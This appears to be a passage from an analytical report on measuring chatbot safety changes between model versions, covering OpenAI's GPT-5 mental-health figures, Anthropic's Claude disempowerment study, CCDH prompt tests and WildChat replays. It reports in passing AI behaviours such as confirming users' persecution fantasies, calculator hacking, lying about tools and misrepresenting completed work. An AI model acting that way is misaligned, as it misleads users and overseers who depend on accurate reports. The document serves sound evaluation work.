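| Area | Fall in production since August | Break-even prompt-mix factor | Failures on the fixed test, August to October | Clinicians' reduction compared with GPT-4o |
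|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 65% | 2.9 | 73% to 8% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 2.9 | 23% to 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 5 | 50% to 3% | 42% |

On the fixed tests, failures fell by 89% for mental health, 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. This is good evidence that the model itself changed in the direction OpenAI describes. It is weaker evidence about the size of the change in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and used the same taxonomies to train the new model and to grade it.

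Case selection may have inflated the largest improvements. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for 13 categories. Failures fell by at least 89% in the two categories with newly built tests, mental health and emotional reliance. In the other 11, the results ranged from a 58% fall to a 12% rise, for extremism. Some of this gap would be expected anyway, since the update was aimed at mental health and emotional reliance. The two explanations are hard to separate without a test whose cases were not chosen because the old model failed them.

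The clinicians' reductions are smaller, but they compare the October version with GPT-4o rather than with the August version. If the October version's rate for mental health was 0.61 times GPT-4o's and 0.35 times the August version's, then the August version's rate was 1.7 times GPT-4o's. The same calculation gives 1.4 for self-harm and 2.9 for emotional reliance. These estimates are unreliable because the clinicians rated difficult conversations, while the production figures cover ordinary use and come from a different grader. But they show that a 65% reduction from the August version and a 39% reduction from GPT-4o could both be true if GPT-5 initially had a higher rate than GPT-4o.

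Disagreement among the clinicians suggests rating errors, which may also make the reported reductions too small. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Two raters who each make independent errors in 15% of cases would agree about 75% of the time. If such raters labelled 50% of GPT-4o's responses and 30% of GPT-5's as undesired, the apparent reduction would be 40%. The true rates would be 50% and about 21%, a reduction of 57%.

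### A rising rate in feedback on Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example when Claude confirms a persecution fantasy or writes someone's messages to a partner. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the historical analysis used a sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025.

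The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but Sharma and colleagues say their data do not allow them to attribute the rise to any model version.

Sharma and colleagues held the classifier and its instructions fixed, but the users, their topics, their reasons for rating a conversation and the models all changed over the year. They could check one of these changes, the shift in topics. The six topic areas with the highest rates became more common, but the rate also rose within those areas, so the shift in topics cannot explain the whole increase. This is the same kind of evidence as a rate standardised by topic, and a hidden change within the topics could still account for the rest.

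That hidden change may be in users' vulnerability, which also became more common in the rated conversations. Users may have had more difficulties or been more willing to tell Claude about them, or a more vulnerable group may have started giving feedback. Sharma and colleagues think a real change in people's lives is unlikely but cannot distinguish between the explanations. Holding vulnerability at its 2024 level would show how much of the rise in the published rate is associated with greater vulnerability. But if newer models made people more comfortable confiding in Claude, that adjustment would also remove part of the models' effect.

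Using rated conversations adds a selection problem that most production samples do not have. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, people complain less about basic failures, so other conversations make up a larger share of the feedback. In a hypothetical month with 100,000 rated conversations, 60,000 are complaints about such failures and 2,000 show disempowerment potential, a rate of 2%. If a better model halves the complaints, the rate becomes 2,000 in 70,000, or 2.9%, although the number showing disempowerment potential has not changed. If the complaints disappeared altogether, the rate would be 5%, so falling complaints could multiply the rate by at most 2.5 in this example. Anthropic could calculate a similar limit for the real effect by counting the complaints in each month.

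The timing does not settle the cause either. The rise developed over several months, and Sharma and colleagues argue that they would expect an immediate step if the release alone were responsible. But users may have moved to the new models gradually, which could spread out such a step, so rates for each model within the same month would be more informative. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs or acted against their values also increased in summer but fell by the end of the period.

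A sensitivity analysis adds little here. If the rate doubled between two months, a prompt-mix factor of 2 would explain it, but that factor now has to include changes in who gives feedback as well as in what people ask. The factors recorded between neighbouring ChatGPT releases don't show how large that combined change could be over a whole year, so it was right not to name a cause.

### The same 120 prompts for two versions

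In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reported that GPT-5 was more dangerous than GPT-4o. The group sent both models the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. GPT-4o gave 52 harmful responses and GPT-5 gave 63, according to Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*.

Identical prompts remove the main problem with OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures, because no hidden difference between users can explain the extra 11 harmful responses.

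Chance could still explain the difference. If the two sets of responses were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 3 percentage points fewer harmful responses under GPT-5 to 22 more. Because the prompts were the same, a paired test could give a firmer answer, but it requires the number of prompts on which only one model gave a harmful response. The totals of 63 for GPT-5 and 52 for GPT-4o are compatible with very different results. If GPT-5 alone gave a harmful response on 11 prompts and GPT-4o alone on none, the p-value is 0.001. It is 0.04 if those counts are 18 and 7, and about 0.35 if they are 63 and 52, which would mean that no prompt drew a harmful response from both models.

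The result also might not carry over to what people really ask. Suppose only GPT-5 failed on 18 prompts and only GPT-4o failed on 7. The two models would tie if prompts like the 7 were 1.6 times as common in real use as in the test, and prompts like the 18 were 1.6 times rarer. A set of 120 prompts written by campaigners could easily differ from real traffic by that much. But if GPT-4o never failed alone, no reweighting of these prompts could make GPT-5 look safer.

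An earlier CCDH test shows how much the rate can depend on the test. Commbox's *Fake friend* reports 638 harmful responses out of 1,200, or 53%. That test also used GPT-4o, so the same nominal model scored 53% in one CCDH study and 43% in another. This 10-point gap is slightly larger than the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

The largest difference between the models was in how often they encouraged the user to continue the risky conversation, rather than in harmful content itself. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that GPT-5 encouraged this 99% of the time and GPT-4o only 9%. Neither sampling error nor any plausible change in the mix of prompts would remove a gap that wide. Whether an offer to continue is harmful depends on what it offers, and the percentage does not distinguish an offer of further methods from an offer to help find a counsellor.

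The definition of harm may also favour one version. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give a limited, safe answer in some cases where older models would refuse. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarises CCDH's view that this works less well than refusing. A grader who counts any enabling information as harmful, even beside a warning, will tend to rate a model that gives partial answers as more harmful. CCDH used such a definition in another test of GPT-5. A second grader with a narrower definition could show how much the figures of 52 and 63 depend on the definition used.

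OpenAI replied that CCDH had used GPT-5 through the API, the interface for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards. If so, the test compared two models rather than two versions of ChatGPT, and the order could be different for the full products. OpenAI also said that the test missed the October update. Even if both objections are right, the result could still be correct for the models that CCDH tested. In September, CCDH researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl had also obtained harmful responses from GPT-5 through ChatGPT itself. This shows that ChatGPT's safeguards could fail, but CCDH's report on that test, *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, gives no harmful-output rate and no comparison with GPT-4o.

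Later studies have used more prompts and newer models. In 2026 Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts and found that it performed worse in some areas after a version for teenagers launched, according to Mint's *Is OpenAI’s ‘ChatGPT For Teens’ Unsafe?* Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, as Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports. A larger test reduces sampling error, but its results still depend on which prompts the testers choose.

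### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can avoid writing their own prompts by using real conversations that anyone can download, such as those in WildChat. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 to people who agreed to the release of their conversations, and collected about a million of them. An outsider can replay these conversations through two newer models, which makes WildChat a fixed third population.

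Sheahan and Carroll tested how well this predicts real harm by replaying about 100,000 of the conversations with five OpenAI models and comparing the results with production rates in 19 categories. They found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. If the predicted rate is 10 per 100,000, the production rate could easily be 1 or 100 per 100,000. The method can separate common failures from very rare ones, but it is far too imprecise to check a published fall of 65%.

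Comparisons between models do somewhat better than chance. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category, the WildChat and production rankings had an average correlation of 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement). Williams and colleagues found that WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in production, even though the original conversations came from much older models.

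In the six categories most closely tied to tool use or multi-step work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few predictions close to zero could inflate that ratio, but larger errors in these categories are unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

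Outsiders face two further disadvantages. First, they usually cannot read the models' private reasoning, as OpenAI's graders could. Williams and colleagues found that the average error for misaligned conduct rose only from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without that reasoning, but Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Second, outsiders may have access only to the API. Sheahan and Carroll ran the replays with the same safety systems as production, so their accuracy figures may not apply to API-only tests. OpenAI raised this objection against CCDH.

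Detecting a change in rare harm also requires a very large replay. At a rate of 12.6 per 100,000, the old version would produce about 13 harmful responses in a replay of 100,000 conversations, and a version 65% safer would produce about 4. If the two sets of responses are independent, that difference is only about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Replaying all million conversations would detect it clearly but require generating ten times as many responses.

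Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. This shows that WildChat can reveal broad differences between models, but it does not validate the rates for other companies, because none of them supplied production figures for comparison.

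### What a developer should publish

A developer could make its claims much easier to check without releasing any conversations. OpenAI has already published most of the necessary kinds of information for its replay study. An outside analysis of two versions needs at least the following.

- The developer should give the number of graded responses and the number of harmful ones for each version and category. It should also say how many accounts produced the harmful responses.
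- It should give the dates of both samples, and of any change to the system prompt, the safeguards or the routing during those periods.
- It should state the sampling rules: which products and users it included, whom it left out, and whether the rate is a share of all responses or only of those in sensitive conversations.
- It should describe the traffic mix in both periods, with the harmful-output rate for each broad topic. Outsiders could then standardise the rates and compare the remaining hidden difference with the recorded changes.
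- It should disclose any change to the grader or the definitions of harm, and run one fixed grader on both samples.
- It should publish one replayed cross-comparison, in which both versions answer the same conversations from the old version's traffic.

Outsiders can judge a change between versions better from published numbers than from a chart. In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and published results for the versions of 7 and 29 October. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the score on OpenAI's mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the older score was equally precise and the errors were independent, the fall is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.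 OpenAI also said that the new version did worse on all six measures of factual errors, but it showed those rates only in a chart, so readers cannot make the same calculation.

The cross-comparison would add the most because it supplies the average that ordinary logs lack. The old version should also answer the conversations again, so that faults in the replay system affect both versions' results. Suppose OpenAI had replayed its August conversations about mental health and found that the October version gave 60% fewer undesired responses than the August one. The model factor would then be 0.40, and dividing the published ratio of 0.35 by it gives 0.875. The model would account for most of the 65% fall, and the change of prompts, together with any mismatch between replay and production, would have lowered the rate by another 12.5%.
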